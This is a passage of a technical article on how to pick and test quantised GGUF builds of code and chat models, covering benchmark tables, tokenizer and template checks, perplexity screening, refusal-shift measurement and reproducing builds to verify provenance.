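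On Python problems the gain is also smaller. Patodiya ran 24 of Ollama's Qwen2.5-Coder builds on 542 problems, using a MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory:

| Build | Listed size (GB) | Problems solved | Energy per solved problem (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Q4_K_M | 4.7 | 396 | 146 |
| 7B, Q3_K_M | 3.8 | 388 | 187 |
| 7B, Q2_K | 3.0 | 363 | 141 |
| 3B, Q8_0 | 3.3 | 363 | 89 |
| 3B, Q4_K_M | 1.9 | 366 | 69 |
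| 3B, Q3_K_M | 1.6 | 7 | 4,708 |

The 7B model at Q3_K_M solved 22 more problems than the 3B model at Q4_K_M, which is half its size, but that lead isn't significant after correction for the 276 possible pairs of builds. At Q2_K, the 7B model no longer had a lead and used twice as much energy per solved problem. That twofold difference persisted when Patodiya repeated part of the test five times. Q3_K_M also used more energy than Q4_K_M, but this difference may not be real because the other energy figures come from single sessions.

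The last row is the broken build that an importance matrix would have partly repaired. A 1.5B build at Q8_0, the same size on disk, solved 313 problems, so a rule about model size doesn't help if the particular file is broken.

None of these GGUF comparisons goes beyond 14 billion weights, so the 32B case needs some extrapolation. Eight-bit rounding barely affects quality, so the eight-bit 14B build should score about as well as its original. The three-bit 32B build should score somewhat below its original. Kurt's Q3_K builds of an 8B model lost 0.7 to 4 points on average, and the 32B reasoning model that Zhao and colleagues tested barely changed at Q3_K_M. The three-bit 32B build is probably the better choice if its original leads the 14B original by ten points on the kind of work the user has in mind, but not if the two originals score about the same.

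The larger model will also be slower to start answering about a long document, because a 32B model does 2.3 times as much arithmetic for each token of the prompt. Once it starts, files of similar size generate text at similar speeds. A model of intermediate size may be available as an alternative. One with 24 billion weights takes 14.7 GB at 4.9 bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, whose research Patodiya cites, found four bits almost universally the best use of a fixed total number of bits.

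### Template, tokenizer and importance matrix

Once a build fits, the cheapest checks come first, because a fault in the prompt format would distort every later measurement. This command, from the `gguf` Python package, prints a file's metadata:

```
gguf-dump --no-tensors model-Q3_K_M.gguf
```

The output should include a pre-tokenizer type (`tokenizer.ggml.pre`) and a chat template (`tokenizer.chat_template`) that matches the developer's. The tester can then run the same text through llama.cpp's `llama-tokenize` and the original tokenizer, and compare the token IDs.

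*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes this check for a Tamil language model. llama.cpp had no entry for the model's pre-tokenizer, so the developers declared the closest match, which differs only in how it treats two invisible joining characters. Token numbers agreed on all 961 test texts, but none of the texts contained either character, so the check didn't test the one known difference. Sample text should include whatever is unusual about the intended use, such as code indentation, rare scripts or special symbols.

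This step catches faults that look like rounding damage but have other causes. It does not test the weights. It needs to be done in the program that will run the build, since Ollama and llama.cpp can apply different templates to the same file.

If the publisher recorded an importance matrix, the same printout shows entries that begin with `quantize.imatrix`. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found these entries in 62 of 198 popular GGUF files, most of them four-bit or larger. A missing record is a warning sign for a three-bit build of a small model, because some of these builds fail without a matrix.

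A missing imatrix record is only a warning. Publishers can leave the record out with the option `--hide-imatrix`, and many builds work well without a matrix. Qwen's Q3_K_M build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has no record, yet it solved 125 of 164 problems in Patodiya's tests, more than any build at that level that has one. Its label suggests that Qwen applied AWQ scaling before rounding. A record does not guarantee success either, since Unsloth's failed builds of Llama-3.2-1B had one.

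### Distance from the original

The next step is to measure the perplexity of the build and the original on the same text with the same settings. In Patodiya's tests, twenty chunks of 512 tokens were enough to identify the broken builds, whose perplexities were 27 to 5,700 times those of the originals. The four-bit builds stayed within about 5% of the originals. A cut-off anywhere between 10 and 25 times the original's perplexity would have caught all five broken builds she measured, but she chose that range after seeing the results and doesn't know how many working builds it would reject.

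Singh and colleagues recommend either the same check or asking the build to define 100 common words. Both tests catch a build that has stopped working. KL divergence is more informative for a build that works but behaves differently from the original. Measuring an eight-bit build of the same model on the same text gives a value for comparison.

Both measurements use plain text, so they don't detect a bad chat template. They also can't distinguish a corrupted file from one made without an importance matrix. They predict usefulness poorly in the middle range, where some of Patodiya's repaired builds had high perplexity but still solved many problems.

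Someone who needs a three-bit build because they are short of memory probably can't fit the original model in memory for comparison. They can run the original slowly from disk, rent a larger machine for an hour, or use a Q8_0 build as the reference instead. In most models, Q8_0 is close enough to the original for judging three-bit damage.

Comparing a few replies by eye is a poor way to test a quantised build. The Agaram developers compared eight replies from each build with the original model's replies. The 8-bit build matched five word for word and the 4-bit build matched none, and the developers recommended using 8 bits or more. One 4-bit reply was plainly wrong, saying that a pair of slippers contains 12. The other mismatches are weak evidence of damage, since even 8-bit builds of other models reproduce fewer than half of longer replies exactly.

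### The tasks themselves

For programming models, Patodiya's *Broken on Arrival* includes a ready-made screening test of 15 Python problems. She took them from 39 problems that all 23 of her known working builds solved. A build passes if it solves at least nine of the 15. Generating the answers took 12 to 105 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card, with a median of 30 seconds.

To find out what the screen misses, she gave further problems to 66 builds that it hadn't flagged, and none was non-functional. The screen could still have missed some broken files, because finding none among the 56 builds she drew at random is compatible with up to 22 among the 223 they represent. The screen also tests only Python and detects only near-total failure. The two-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, for example, passed despite its poor results on harder problems.

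Simpler automatic checks did worse. Looking for repeated phrases and answers that reached the length limit identified four of the seven broken builds and wrongly flagged six others. It missed three, including the Q3_K_M build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, whose output was fluent.

If Patodiya had drawn 15 problems at random from the full set of 164, 94% of the possible screens would have flagged at least one working build. A quick screen, including one for translation or summarising, should therefore contain only tasks that the model's eight-bit build reliably gets right.

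Measuring a moderate loss takes many more questions. If a tenth of the answers flip between the reference and the three-bit build, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points with 200 questions, so only a loss of more than about 4.5 points can be distinguished from chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1 point. The questions should resemble the real work in subject, length and language, since a build that does well on short English questions may still lose facts in a 100-page report. Singh and colleagues also advise anyone who depends on exact word meanings, for example in teaching or technical writing, to test the particular file.

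### Refusals in pairs

Task scores are of little use for measuring refusals, which can shift in either direction without any loss of ability. A proper test compares the original model, an eight-bit build and the three-bit build. Each receives the same harmful requests, along with harmless requests that sound alarming, and token selection is fixed.

The tester then compares each build with the original, counting new refusals and new compliance separately. As in Kaya's experiments, the eight-bit build shows how much of this change is numerical noise. A shift in the three-bit build is meaningful if it is significant under McNemar's test and clearly larger than the eight-bit build's. With 500 requests and a tenth of the verdicts changing, the standard error of the shift is 1.4 percentage points.

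The judge needs a third label for gibberish, and replies need to be long enough to show whether the model actually complies. A person should also read a sample of the replies, particularly those whose label changed.

This procedure catches a general shift towards compliance or towards refusing too much. It can miss a shift that appears only in a style of request the set doesn't include, like those Kaya found. Someone without enough memory to run the original model can use Q8_0 as the baseline and Q6_K as the control, but this will miss any change that eight-bit rounding has already caused.

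### Where a file came from

All these tests examine behaviour, so they don't establish that a file is a quantised copy of the model in its name. A digital signature on the original weights doesn't cover a build that a volunteer made from them, and the volunteer's own signature proves only who published it. The direct check is to repeat the quantisation and see whether the resulting file is identical.

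Liu and Tsai checked whether outsiders could do this for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable files. None recorded everything needed. GGUF has no standard field for the llama.cpp release or for how it was compiled, and only 19 of the model cards named the release.

Some published files can be reproduced exactly, however. Liu and Tsai took four of bartowski's repositories, which include the 16-bit file and the importance matrix, and tried to rebuild a Q4_K_M and a Q8_0 file from each. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of the eight. After they copied each tensor's type from the finished file and chose the right compiler setting, seven matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. The eighth came from an older llama.cpp release whose output also depended on the processor's instruction set. For one small model, they used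 the same method to reproduce all 23 published quantisation types.

The compiler setting controls whether the processor may combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. The difference is tiny, but it occasionally makes llama.cpp's search choose a different scale, which changes some of the stored codes. In one Q4_K_M build, this changed perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750. A failed match therefore doesn't prove tampering unless the tester has reproduced the publisher's settings.

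Recalculating the importance matrix doesn't reliably reproduce a build either. Liu and Tsai used the same sample text and release, but every set of averages differed slightly, typically by about one part in 18,000. That was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a build has to supply the matrix itself.

An exact match shows that a file was made from particular weights with a particular recipe, but not that the file works. Patodiya exactly rebuilt files that were broken. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that people can also exploit GGUF quantisation.

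Publishers sometimes replace a build under the same name, and test results apply only to the file that produced them. Users can identify the file they tested by recording its SHA-256 hash, a short value that changes if any byte of the file changes.
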